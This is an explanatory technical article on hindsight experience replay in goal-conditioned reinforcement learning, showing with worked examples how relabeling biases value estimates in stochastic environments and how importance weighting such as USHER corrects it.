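# Bias in Hindsight Relabeling: Random Outcomes and Skewed Goals

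## What is hindsight relabeling, and what does it change in the data?

Hindsight relabeling is a method for training agents that pursue goals, such as a robot arm putting a box in a given place or a language model carrying out a user's request. When an attempt misses its goal, the method stores the record as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did bring about. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version for simulated robots, and researchers have since extended it to agents that take instructions in words. Each relabeled record is accurate, since the agent did reach that outcome, but a large collection of them can still give a wrong picture of how reliable an action is or what the agent will have to do.

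### Goals, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$ (for a robot moving a box, the robot's joint angles and the box's position), the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$. Each step receives a reward, a number that scores it. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a goal $g$. Its policy, the rule for choosing actions, takes the goal as an input, so one policy can serve many goals. A trajectory is the ordered record of states and actions in one attempt.

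Often the reward only indicates whether the agent has succeeded. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) released a benchmark of robot tasks in which a step earns 0 if the object is within 5 cm of its target and −1 otherwise. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse. It is attractive because nobody has to design it, whereas a reward for partial progress takes expert tuning and can steer the agent toward the wrong behavior.

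Many algorithms learn a Q-value, $Q(s,a,g)$: the expected sum of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing $g$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. They learn it with the Bellman update, which moves the current estimate toward a target:

$$Q(s,a,g)\;\leftarrow\; r(s',g)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g)$$

The formula sets an action's value to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Each update uses a single observed next state $s'$, so over many updates the estimate settles near the average over the next states in the training data. That average is correct only if those states occur there as often as they do in the environment, a condition that relabeling can break.

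Sparse rewards stall learning when no trajectory reaches its goal. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the value Andrychowicz and colleagues used, an agent that receives −1 at every step forever has a Q-value of $-1/(1-0.98) = -50$. The updates push every action's Q-value toward −50, so the agent has no basis for preferring one action over another.

A toy problem in the same paper shows how quickly this happens. A state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion rows, and a trajectory of 40 steps visits at most 41 of them. A standard Q-learning algorithm with a neural network solved the task only up to 13 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues argued that better exploration does not help, because the space is too big to search. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) describes the same difficulty in continuous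 spaces. In a noisy environment with $n$ dimensions, the chance of landing within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a goal shrinks like $\varepsilon^n$, so in six dimensions, halving $\varepsilon$ makes success about 64 times rarer.

### Hindsight experience replay

The 2017 algorithm, hindsight experience replay or HER, gets around this by using the fact that every trajectory reaches something. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, a later paper on correcting HER, describe the procedure in a form that is easy to follow:

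1. Draw a goal and a starting state, run the current policy with some random exploration, and record the trajectory.
2. Store the trajectory in the replay buffer, a large memory of past experience from which training draws its samples.
3. Draw one step from the buffer. With probability $1/(k+1)$, keep the original goal. Otherwise pick a random later state from the same trajectory and substitute the goal that this state satisfies.
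4. Recompute the reward for whichever goal the step now carries.
5. Apply the Bellman update.

The usual choice for $k$ is 4 or 8. With $k=4$, four samples in five carry a substituted goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote $k$ extra copies of each step into the buffer instead of swapping goals during sampling, which gives the same proportions. The procedure also needs a function that maps a state to a goal that the state satisfies. For a robot moving a box, this function simply returns the box's position.

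"Hindsight Experience Replay" (HER) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. Ordinary reinforcement learning records a failure and little else. HER also records that the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. After enough such records, the neural network can interpolate to the net's actual position.

Andrychowicz and colleagues justified swapping the goal after the fact by reasoning that the goal influences the agent's actions but not the environment's dynamics. A puck, for example, slides the same way whatever the player was aiming at. This reasoning holds for any goal picked without regard to the outcome. HER, however, picks the goal based on the outcome, so the reasoning can fail in a stochastic environment, where the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

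In the 2017 experiments, HER raised the limit on the bit-flipping problem from 13 bits to 50. The main experiments used a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper and three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a point in the air. The underlying algorithm, DDPG (a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions), solved none of the tasks without relabeling and nearly all instances of all three with it. Drawing the substitute goal from later in the same trajectory worked best, and no other rule for choosing goals came close to solving the sliding task. Performance dropped when $k$ was above 8, because too few samples with original goals remained. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise added to the observations.

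These tests provide little evidence about what happens under randomness, since the training ran in a physics simulator and Blier and Ollivier count standard robotic control among the deterministic settings. *GCHR* (2025), a method for goal-conditioned learning, still starts with the same step, substituting goals achieved later in the trajectory.

### When the goal is a sentence

When goals are expressed in words, the function from states to achieved goals is no longer trivial. A camera image is not labeled with the instruction the robot has just fulfilled, and several instructions may fit. For example, lifting a banana satisfies both "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow" (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023, *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*). A component usually called the relabeler has to choose the instruction.

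*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trained a relabeler from scratch in a small grid world, using the agent's own successes, where the environment had confirmed that the outcome matched the instruction. This requires the agent to succeed many times first, and relabeling began only after 1,000 successful trajectories. Sumers and colleagues avoided this requirement by using a pretrained vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text. They showed it the last image of each trajectory, asked what the object was, and used the answer as the new instruction. They also replaced Q-learning with training the agent to imitate the relabeled trajectories. Success at lifting a named object rose from 7.1% to 64.4%, although only 54.7% of the generated labels contained the right object name. With perfect labels, the success rate was 97.9%.

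Relabeling works the same way for language agents that work entirely in text. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. The agent is told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It takes a mug from the coffee machine, puts it in the fridge, and never gets to the cabinet. A second language model reads the finished trajectory and outputs the goal the agent did achieve, putting a mug in the fridge. The new instruction and the old actions form a training pair, and supervised fine-tuning trains the agent to reproduce those actions when given that instruction. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies the idea to failed web-browsing and tool-use runs.

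The language version of relabeling now also works with reinforcement learning in robotics. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt relative to the average of a group of attempts at the same instruction. If the whole group fails, every relative score is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the group. The paper adds a relabeler that proposes a new instruction based on one failed attempt. For example, if a robot should have put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there instead, the relabeler proposes "put the tape in the bowl". It then scores the whole group against that instruction. On a physical arm, success on the original task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone.

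### Two changes to the data

A relabeler can mislabel what happened, and better models should reduce these errors. The two distortions discussed here remain even when every label is true.

Plappert and colleagues were already uneasy about this in 2018, writing that HER alters the joint distribution of the replayed samples "in an unprincipled way". It helps to write that distribution as a product. A training sample consists of a state, an action, a next state and a goal, and

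$$p(s,a,s',g)=p(g)\;p(s,a\mid g)\;p(s'\mid s,a,g).$$

The last factor, $p(s'\mid s,a,g)$, equals $p(s'\mid s,a)$ if the goal was fixed before the attempt began, because the goal doesn't affect how the environment responds to an action. This equality can fail when the goal is taken from the outcome. Plappert and colleagues imagined an action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the attempt. With 100 possible states, the action reaches any given one 1% of the time. But each relabeled copy uses the state the action reached as its goal, so among the relabeled copies for any goal, the action always reaches it. The resulting overestimate of an action's chance of reaching a goal is called hindsight bias, a term from psychology. Plappert and colleagues added that they had not noticed the problem in practice, and Blier and Ollivier later proved that HER has no such bias in deterministic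 environments where every goal is reachable.

The factor $p(g)$ is the goal distribution, or how often each goal occurs. Before relabeling, it reflects what the designers or users asked for. Relabeling shifts it toward what the agent achieved. Goal skew is a mismatch between the relabeled goals and the tasks the agent will face, and it can occur even when outcomes aren't random. For example, a robot that always drops the mug on the nearest table produces correct data about that table but none about the cabinet.

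The 2017 experiments seem to include an example of this. In the pick-and-place task, every target was initially in the air, and Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train any policy until they started half of the attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found that these starts were unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. They do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that an untrained arm leaves the box on the table, so the early achieved goals were all table positions and had little in common with the targets in the air.

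The network often generalizes from goals it has practiced to goals it has not. In a simulated kitchen, Xu and colleagues saw success at closing a microwave rise from zero to 60% with the help of relabeled attempts at tasks such as pulling the door open. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), a paper on exploration with human feedback, describes this transfer from accomplished to desired goals as the key to these methods, but unreliable across domains and ways of representing goals.

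Hindsight bias and goal skew can occur separately, and correcting one does not correct the other. For example, restoring the mix of goals that users ask for would still leave lucky outcomes over-represented within each goal. The middle factor, $p(s,a\mid g)$, also changes, because the agent chose its actions while pursuing a different goal. In principle, this change does not bias Q-learning, because the Bellman target depends on what follows an action, not on how often the agent chose it. It can bias methods that imitate trajectories or adjust the policy directly, as GRPO does.

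### Importance weights

The standard statistical remedy for data drawn from the wrong distribution is to count some samples more than others. If samples come from a distribution $p$ and the quantity of interest is an average under another distribution $q$, each sample $x$ gets the importance weight

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

its probability under the wanted distribution divided by its probability under the actual one. The weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of the wanted one, as *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) recalls in its introduction.

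Suppose a gripper drops a wet glass half the time. Among 100 stored attempts with the goal "glass on the shelf", 90 show the glass held and only 10 show it dropped, because relabeling moved most of the drops to other goals. The raw data therefore give a 90% estimate for the chance of holding the glass. To correct this, each outcome is weighted by its true probability divided by its share of the data. A held glass gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a dropped one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 90 held glasses and the 10 dropped ones then each count as 50, so the estimate returns to 50%. The same arithmetic works for goals. If users ask for an easy and a hard task equally often, but the relabeled data contain nine easy examples for every hard one, an easy example gets a weight of about 0.56 and a hard one gets 5.

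The method works only if every outcome with a positive probability under the wanted distribution occurs in the data, a condition that *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) states for classifiers. If no stored attempt shows a dropped glass, there is no sample to weight. Noise also makes the method less accurate. In the example, ten samples carry half of the total weight, and if there had been 13 drops by chance instead of 10, they would have counted as 65 instead of 50.

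Noise gets much worse when weights multiply along a trajectory. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they tried to account for actions the robot had chosen under the old instruction. The exact weight is a product, over all steps so far, of each action's probability under the new instruction divided by its probability under the old one. On their data, the median product was about $2\times10^{-12}$, and one in six was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. To reduce the noise, they kept only the ratio for the current step, whose median was 0.94, and accepted some bias.

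## Why does relabeling make lucky actions look reliable, and when does it not?

Hindsight bias appears even in an environment with a single decision. The example below illustrates this with made-up numbers and does not come from any of the papers.

An agent has two ways to reach its goal G. The risky step reaches G immediately with probability $p=0.5$ and otherwise drops the agent into a trap. The safe route always reaches G in three steps. An attempt ends at G or in the trap. The reward is 1 for arriving at G and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The Q-value of an action is the chance of arriving, reduced by 10% for each step after the first. The risky step is worth 0.5 and the safe route is worth $0.9^2=0.81$, so a learner with correct Q-values takes the safe route.

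### Counting the samples

Suppose the agent tries the risky step 100 times, always with G as its original goal, and HER adds four relabeled samples for each original one ($k=4$). When an attempt reaches G, the only later state is G, so the relabeled samples also have G as their goal. When an attempt ends in the trap, the relabeled samples have the trap as their goal.

| Outcome | Attempts | Original samples | Relabeled samples |
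|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches G | 50 | 50 with goal G | 200 with goal G |
| Agent falls into the trap | 50 | 50 with goal G | 200 with goal "trap" |

To estimate how good the risky step is for reaching G, the learner averages over the samples with goal G. There are 300 of them, and 250 show the agent arriving. The apparent success rate is therefore 250/300, or 0.83. For any $p$ and $k$ it is

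$$\frac{(k+1)\,p}{(k+1)\,p+(1-p)}=\frac{(k+1)\,p}{1+kp}.$$

The estimate for the safe route stays at 0.81 because its first step leads to the same next state whatever the sample's goal is. The estimate for the risky step is higher, at 0.83, so the learner picks that step, and the learner's real success rate drops from 100% to 50%.

The estimate is too high because relabeling moved 200 of the 250 samples showing a failure to a different goal. Every sample with the goal "trap" shows the risky step ending in the trap, so the step looks 100% reliable for getting there. The two apparent chances add up to 183%, although the outcomes are mutually exclusive.

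More data doesn't correct the wrong estimate, because the number of attempts cancels out of the formula. Acting on the estimate doesn't correct it either. The agent takes the risky step more often and fails half the time, but relabeling again moves four fifths of the new failure samples to the goal "trap".

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Relabeling multiplies the odds by $k+1$, so the even odds of the risky step become 5 to 1. The table shows the effect for the two usual values of $k$.

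| True success rate | Apparent rate, $k=4$ | Apparent rate, $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An inflated estimate leads to a wrong choice only if it changes which action ranks highest. With $k=4$ and a safe route worth 0.81, the learner chooses wrongly when the risky step's true success rate is between about 0.46 and 0.81. With $k=3$, the 50% step would look 80% reliable, and the learner would still take the safe route because 0.80 is just below 0.81.

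The distortion is worse when the agent practices many goals, which is the normal case. Let $q$ be the share of risky attempts that aimed at G. Each attempt contributes on average $q$ original samples with goal G, while each arrival at G still contributes $k$ relabeled ones. Relabeling therefore multiplies the apparent odds of success by $1+k/q$ instead of $1+k$. With $k=4$ and one attempt in ten aimed at G, the factor is 41, and a step that works half the time looks 98% reliable.

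Schramm and colleagues call this a survivorship bias, because any goal drawn from the rest of the trajectory is one the agent went on to reach. They saw the same mistake in a small grid world, where HER took a shortcut that had a 75% chance of stopping the robot, while Q-learning without relabeling went the long way around.

### The general formula

The same paper gives a formula for the bias that covers longer trajectories and any number of outcomes. Let $f(g\mid s')$ be the probability that HER gives a sample the goal $g$ when the action led to the next state $s'$. Let $f(g\mid s,a)$ be the same probability averaged over all the next states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of next states among the samples that carry goal $g$:

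$$p(s'\mid s,a,g)=\frac{p(g\mid s,a,s')\;p(s'\mid s,a)}{p(g\mid s,a)}.$$

The next step uses the Markov property, which holds if the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. HER draws its substitute goals from $s'$ and the states after it. Once $s'$ is fixed, $s$ and $a$ have no further influence on those states, so $p(g\mid s,a,s')$ is simply $f(g\mid s')$. This gives Proposition 1 of the paper, here in shortened notation:

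$$p(s'\mid s,a,g)=p(s'\mid s,a)\;\frac{f(g\mid s')}{f(g\mid s,a)}.$$

The full version also conditions on the original goal and the number of steps left in the attempt, because both affect where the trajectory goes next.

In the example, when the agent reaches G, the sample always has the goal G, so $f(\text{G}\mid\text{G})=1$. When the agent falls into the trap, the sample has the goal G only if G was the original goal, so $f(\text{G}\mid\text{trap})=1/5$. The average over the two equally likely outcomes is 0.6. The fraction in the formula is $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, for success and $0.2/0.6$, or about 0.33, for failure. Multiplying each by the true probability of 0.5 gives 0.83 and 0.17, the same as the count.

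The fraction in the formula is 1 when the goal is fixed in advance, or when a substitute goal is drawn at random without looking at the trajectory. In these cases, relabeling can be justified in the usual way, by saying that the goal does not affect how the environment responds. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) still gives this justification, but it stops working when the fraction differs from 1, which happens only when the goal comes from what happened after the action.

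*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) was an early paper to apply the term hindsight bias to HER, but it attributed the bias to the agent's behavior, because the policy would probably have chosen a different action if given the substitute goal. That mismatch also exists in deterministic environments, and the formula above does not include it.

When goals are points in a continuous space, such as spots on a table, an agent practically never lands on exactly the spot it aims for, so a relabeled sample practically never carries the original goal. Schramm and colleagues apply this to Q-functions that take two goals as separate inputs, the goal the agent was pursuing and the goal that determines the reward. They use it to prove that when the two goals are identical, the solution of the Bellman equation is correct even without a correction. Samples with identical goals must be original ones, and original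 samples contain successes and failures in their true proportions.

This is only partly reassuring, because a neural network doesn't store a separate value for each pair of goals. It fits the original samples together with relabeled samples for spots a few millimeters away. The relabeled samples are biased, and there are four to eight times as many of them as original samples. According to the paper, the learned values may stay biased unless there is an unacceptably large amount of data.

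### The freeze action

Plappert and colleagues included their random-jump example in a list of open research questions and wrote that the bias could in theory make training impossible in an extremely random environment. Blier and Ollivier later proved a theorem based on the example.

They start from any environment with a finite number $S$ of states and add one action, $a^*$. From any state, $a^*$ sends the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random and freezes it there for good. The reward is 1 for every step the agent spends at its goal. An agent that freezes on the goal therefore collects $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted reward from then on. Since this happens once in $S$ tries, the true value of $a^*$ for an agent that is not already at the goal is

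$$Q^*(s,a^*,g)=\frac{\gamma}{S\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

Theorem 1 states that at every fixed point of HER, the value of $a^*$ is above this number for every goal and every state in which the agent can still move. A fixed point is a set of Q-values that the updates leave unchanged on average, so learning can settle there. The theorem assumes that the learner keeps a separate table entry for each combination of state, action and goal, that exploration gives every action some chance of being chosen, and that the agent has some chance of visiting every state.

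The proof first shows that HER learns the correct values for frozen states, because a frozen agent can only stay where it is. It then shows that the estimated value of $a^*$ depends on the share of samples with goal $g$ in which the agent lands on $g$. That share is $1/S$ in the original samples and 100% in the relabeled ones, because the agent stays frozen where it lands and HER can only take that state as the goal. Any mixture of the two therefore has a share above $1/S$.

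The error can be large. Suppose there are 100 states, $k=4$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and the agent jumps 10,000 times with its original goals spread evenly over the states. For any goal $g$, the agent made about 100 jumps while aiming for $g$, and one of them landed there. Across all goals, about 100 jumps landed on $g$, and these add 400 relabeled samples with goal $g$. Together with the 100 original samples, that makes 500 samples with goal $g$, and in 401 of them the jump landed on $g$. An action that works 1% of the time therefore looks 80% reliable, and its estimated value is 7.2 when the true value is 0.09.

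Suppose the agent could also walk to the goal and stay there. Arriving on the third step is worth $0.9^3/0.1$, or about 7.3, and arriving on the fourth is worth about 6.6. The learner would walk to goals up to three steps away and jump for all the others. Blier and Ollivier write that HER learns to always choose $a^*$, in theory as well as in practice. But Theorem 1 proves only that HER overvalues $a^*$, and in this calculation the learner doesn't choose it for nearby goals.

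In their experiment, HER did not learn to reach its goals when the freeze action was available, while Q-learning without relabeling did. The environment was a continuous space with four coordinates, each running from 0 to 1 and wrapping around at the ends. An action shifted one coordinate by a fixed amount, and the environment added Gaussian noise. Schramm and colleagues later repeated the test and also found that HER settled on freezing every time. Because the environment was designed to expose the bias, these results show that HER can fail outright, but not how often this happens in ordinary tasks.

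### Deterministic environments

In a deterministic environment, the current state and the action determine the next state, so there are no lucky and unlucky outcomes for relabeling to sort under different goals. Averaging $f(g\mid s')$ over the single possible $s'$ gives $f(g\mid s')$, so the fraction in the formula is 1 for every goal.

Relabeling still changes how often each combination of state, action and goal appears in the data. The learner updates some combinations more often than others, but the Bellman target for each is correct. Blier and Ollivier formalize this argument in Theorem 2, where they show that the average HER update is a step toward reducing a weighted squared distance between the current Q-values and their Bellman targets, and that relabeling affects only the weights.

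This works only if every combination has a nonzero weight, since the learner would never update one with zero weight. The theorem therefore requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state, and that exploration gives every action a nonzero probability. In a finite environment, the correct Q-values are then the only fixed point. The theorem concerns the average update, so it does not rule out other problems in training a neural network.

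Random exploration and random starting positions don't cause this bias, because each stored sample records the state the agent was in and the action it took. But if noise enters after the action is recorded, as when a motor slips while carrying out a command, the same command can lead to different next states, and the environment counts as stochastic under the theorem.

The proof also implies that relabeling is unbiased in any environment if the substitute goal is always the one satisfied in the state before the action, because the action's outcome then cannot influence the goal. Blier and Ollivier mention this option but add that it does not solve the problem of sparse rewards.

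### Which noise does harm

Most environments are neither deterministic nor as extreme as the freeze example. How much a particular source of noise matters follows from the formula. Write $w(s')$ for the fraction $f(g\mid s')/f(g\mid s,a)$ and $y(s')$ for the Bellman target that the learner computes when the next state is $s'$. A correct update averages $y$ over the true probabilities of the next states. HER in effect averages $w$ times $y$. Since $w$ itself averages to 1, the error in a single update is the covariance of the two:

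$$\mathbb{E}[w(s')\,y(s')]-\mathbb{E}[y(s')]=\operatorname{Cov}\big(w(s'),\,y(s')\big).$$

For the risky step, $w$ is 1.67 and $y$ is 1 if the agent reaches G. Otherwise, $w$ is 0.33 and $y$ is 0. The covariance of $w$ and $y$ is 0.33, the gap between 0.83 and 0.5.

The covariance is usually positive, because states from which the agent often reached a goal also tend to be good starting points for that goal. But it can be zero or negative, because the fraction $w$ depends on how the agent behaved while collecting the data, whereas $y$ depends on the best behavior the learner knows of.

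Noise that doesn't affect whether the agent reaches the goal is harmless. Suppose a lamp flickers at random while a robot pushes a box. The next state depends on the lamp, but the box ends up in the same place, so neither $w$ nor $y$ changes and the covariance is zero.

Whether relabeling makes lucky actions look reliable depends on how the designer defines a goal. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for learning to reach goals from stored data, uses complete states as goals. If the state includes the lamp, so does the goal, and the relabeled data will exaggerate how reliably a push ends with the lamp on.

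Relabeling does only limited harm when the agent can recover from bad luck. The biased estimate and the correct one are both averages of $y$ over the same possible next states, so they cannot differ by more than the gap between the highest and lowest values of $y$. In the first example that gap was as large as possible, because the agent could not leave the trap. If a failed risky step instead leaves the agent where it started, free to try again, the true value $Q$ of the risky step satisfies $Q=0.5+0.5\times0.9\,Q$, which gives 0.91. Relabeling can raise the estimate to at most 1. The risky step is now better than the safe route, and the learner picks it with or without the bias.

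Blier and Ollivier's continuous environment fits this account. Even without the freeze action, Gaussian noise disturbs every step, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. HER still learned there, including with more than 15 coordinates, where the unbiased algorithms from the same paper failed. The agent can correct a small push off course a step or two later, so all the possible next states are worth about the same.

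The same small push would matter more next to a trap, because more would depend on the outcome. The size of the disturbance is therefore only a rough guide to the bias, but still a useful one. With a simulated car driving around walls, Schramm and colleagues found that HER did well at low noise and overestimated more as the noise increased.

### Hidden state

A deterministic process can look random to an agent that sees only part of it. Suppose the trap in the first example is a trapdoor whose latch is open on half of the attempts, and nothing else varies. If the agent can see the latch, "latch open" and "latch closed" are different states. The risky step always fails in one and always works in the other, so HER learns both values correctly. If the agent cannot see the latch, the two states look the same to it. The risky step then appears to work half the time, and counting the samples gives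 0.83 again.

So the agent's observations have to determine the outcome for relabeling to avoid this bias. Park and colleagues argue that virtually every real environment is stochastic because agents don't observe everything that affects the outcome. For example, a robot's camera does not show the friction of a surface or how full a carton is. Giving the agent the missing information, with another sensor or a memory of what it saw earlier, can remove the bias without changing the relabeling.

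Hidden state also undermines the formula. If the agent can't see something that stays the same throughout an attempt, as the wind might, earlier events give information about later ones that the current observation doesn't. The Markov step in the derivation then fails, and Schramm and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their correction works in such environments.

This helps explain why researchers could use HER for years without running into the bias. The simulated robots of Plappert and colleagues observe positions and velocities directly. Park and colleagues compared four sets of tasks commonly used in earlier work, including these robot tasks, and none included a task with stochastic dynamics.

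Three of the eight types of environment in OGBench include stochastic tasks. One is a maze with two black holes, each of which teleports the agent to one of three exits at random. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the risky step in this maze, where one exit can lie in a dead zone from which the agent cannot reach its goal. In some of the dataset's trajectories, the teleporter happened to save the agent a long walk. Agents trained on this data keep heading for the teleporter, though they succeed only occasionally. The researchers call such a deceptively successful route a path mirage and report that the problem is worst on long tasks, where local errors accumulate.

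Extending the first example to two steps supports the point about long tasks. Suppose that reaching G takes two risky steps in a row, each with a 50% chance of ending in the trap, and keep $k=4$ with every attempt aimed at G. If we count the samples as before, the first step appears to work 67% of the time and the second 83%. Multiplying these gives the learner an estimated 56% chance of reaching G, when the true chance is 25%. This estimate is 2.2 times too high, compared with 1.7 times for one risky step.

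Hindsight bias probably explains only part of what happens in the maze. The methods that Bae and colleagues build on take some of their training goals from later in the same trajectory, so the bias should be present. But these methods also use a loss function that weights targets above the current estimate more heavily than those below it, which is meant to favor the better actions in the dataset. When the learner works only with pairs of successive states, as it does here, it cannot tell a good action from a lucky outcome, so the loss favors both. That would inflate the value of the teleporter even if every training goal were independent of the outcome. Because both effects disappear when the environment is deterministic, separating them would take an experiment that changes only how the learner picks its training goals, rather than a comparison of mazes with and without teleporters.

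## Can importance weights remove the error?

For the risky step, they can. Among the samples with goal $g$, each next state $s'$ appears $f(g\mid s')/f(g\mid s,a)$ times as often as it should, so the importance weight is the inverse of that fraction:

$$w=\frac{f(g\mid s,a)}{f(g\mid s')}.$$

When the agent reaches G, the weight is 0.6/1, or 0.6. When it falls into the trap, the weight is 0.6/0.2, or 3. The 250 successes then have a total weight of 150, as do the 50 failures, so the estimated success rate returns to 0.5.

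The learner can compute these weights without the true success rate, because it gets all three numbers by counting stored samples. For example, 300 of the 500 samples of the risky step have the goal G, so $f(\text{G}\mid s,a)$ is 0.6.

The same weighting also stops the error from growing over several steps. In the version with two risky steps in a row, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5 for the first step and 0.6 and 3 for the second. Both steps then look 50% reliable, and the estimated chance of reaching G falls from 56% to the correct 25%.

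Counting works only if the agent visits the same states repeatedly. A robot arm with continuous joint angles almost never does, so an algorithm has to estimate the probabilities instead. Schramm and colleagues designed USHER ("Unbiased Sampling for Hindsight Experience Replay") to do this with neural networks.

### How USHER works

One training update goes roughly as follows:

1. Draw a stored step from the replay buffer, together with the goal the agent was pursuing at the time. This is the policy goal $g_\pi$, and it stays as it was.
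2. Choose another goal, the reward goal $g_r$, which determines the reward. Usually this is a goal the agent achieved later in the same trajectory, as in HER. In a fraction $\alpha$ of cases, draw it uniformly from all possible goals instead.
3. Estimate how likely the agent was to achieve $g_r$ later on, given the state and action, and again given the next state.
4. Compute the weight $W$ from the two estimates.
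5. Apply the Bellman update with the reward for $g_r$, and count the sample $W$ times.

HER has only one goal per sample and overwrites it. USHER keeps both, so its Q-value has two goals as inputs. It gives the expected reward for $g_r$ when the agent is trying to reach $g_\pi$:

$$Q(s,a,g_\pi,g_r)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,r(s',g_r)+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s',g_\pi),g_\pi,g_r)\,\big].$$

Here $\pi(s',g_\pi)$ is the action that the policy chooses in $s'$ when its goal is $g_\pi$. Suppose a robot tries to put a mug in a cabinet and drops it on a table. With the cabinet as policy goal and the table as reward goal, the Q-value estimates how often a robot aiming for the cabinet leaves the mug on the table. When the robot later acts on a real request, both goal inputs are set to the requested goal. The relabeled samples help with that request only because the network generalizes from pairs of different goals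 to pairs of identical ones.

The separation matters for the weights because what an agent achieves later depends on the goal it is pursuing. From the same spot in front of the table, a robot aiming for the cabinet and a robot aiming for the sink will leave the mug in different places. The probabilities in step 3 therefore depend on $g_\pi$, and USHER can condition on $g_\pi$ because it has not overwritten that goal.

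Learning these probabilities takes no labels, since every trajectory shows which goals the agent went on to achieve. For continuous goals the network learns a density, which measures how concentrated the achieved goals are around a given point. Written with these densities, the weight in the paper's Proposition 2 is

$$W=\frac{f(g_r\mid s,a,g_\pi)}{\alpha\,f(g_r\mid s,a,g_\pi)+(1-\alpha)\,f(g_r\mid s',g_\pi)}.$$

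With $\alpha=0$, this is the simple weight from the beginning of the section. The extra term comes from the uniformly drawn goals. Take all the samples with a particular state, action and pair of goals. If the reward goal was drawn without regard to the outcome, the next states occur with their true probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$. If it came from the rest of the trajectory, they occur with the distorted ones. When a share $\alpha$ of the samples has goals of the first sort, the next states in the whole set follow

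$$p(s'\mid s,a)\left[\alpha+(1-\alpha)\frac{f(g_r\mid s',g_\pi)}{f(g_r\mid s,a,g_\pi)}\right].$$

Dividing the true probability by this expression gives $W$, so the weight is exact when $\alpha$ is the share for the given goal. If goals are drawn uniformly from all goals, this share is smaller for goals the agent achieves often and larger for goals it rarely achieves. The calculations below hold the share fixed at $\alpha$.

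Each weight in USHER concerns the outcome of a single step, so USHER avoids the noisy products of ratios that Xu and colleagues ran into. However, the density it uses is difficult to learn because it has to summarize everything that may happen after that step.

### Why some goals must ignore the outcome

If the learner used only relabeled goals, every sample with goal G would show the agent reaching G, because each sample's goal would be the outcome the agent reached. The 50 falls into the trap would all be stored under the goal "trap". No weight could restore them to the data for G, and the simple weight would divide by $f(\text{G}\mid\text{trap})=0$.

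HER avoids this in the risky-step example by keeping the original goal in one of every five samples. In a continuous space, the original goals do not help in the same way, because the exact spot one attempt reached is practically never another attempt's original goal. USHER therefore adds goals that it samples independently of the trajectory. The agent will have failed to reach some of these goals, so they supply the missing failures.

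The table shows the weights for the risky step with different ways of choosing goals. The true success rate is 0.5 throughout.

| Goals in the data | $\alpha$ | Failures among samples with goal G | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=4$, every attempt aimed at G | 0 | 16.7% | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| | 0.01 | 17.0% | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| | 0.1 | 20.0% | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| $k=4$, one attempt in ten aimed at G | 0 | 2.4% | 0.51 | 21 |
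| | 0.01 | 2.9% | 0.51 | 17.5 |
| | 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.54 | 7 |
| Relabeled goals only | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | undefined |
| | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.50 | 100 |
| | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0.53 | 10 |

In every row that contains failures, the weighted estimate is exactly 0.5, but the rows differ in how many samples provide the correction. A sample gets the largest possible weight, $1/\alpha$, when the agent could not have achieved the sample's goal from the next state, because $f(g_r\mid s',g_\pi)$ is then zero and only the term with $\alpha$ remains in the denominator.

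A small $\alpha$ makes the estimate noisy. With relabeled goals only and $\alpha=0.01$, 1,000 samples with goal G contain on average 5 failures, each with a weight of 100. If there are 7 instead, the estimated success rate drops from 0.50 to 0.42. With $\alpha=0.1$, there are on average 50 failures, each with a weight of 10. An equally unlucky draw would contain about 57 failures and give an estimate of about 0.47.

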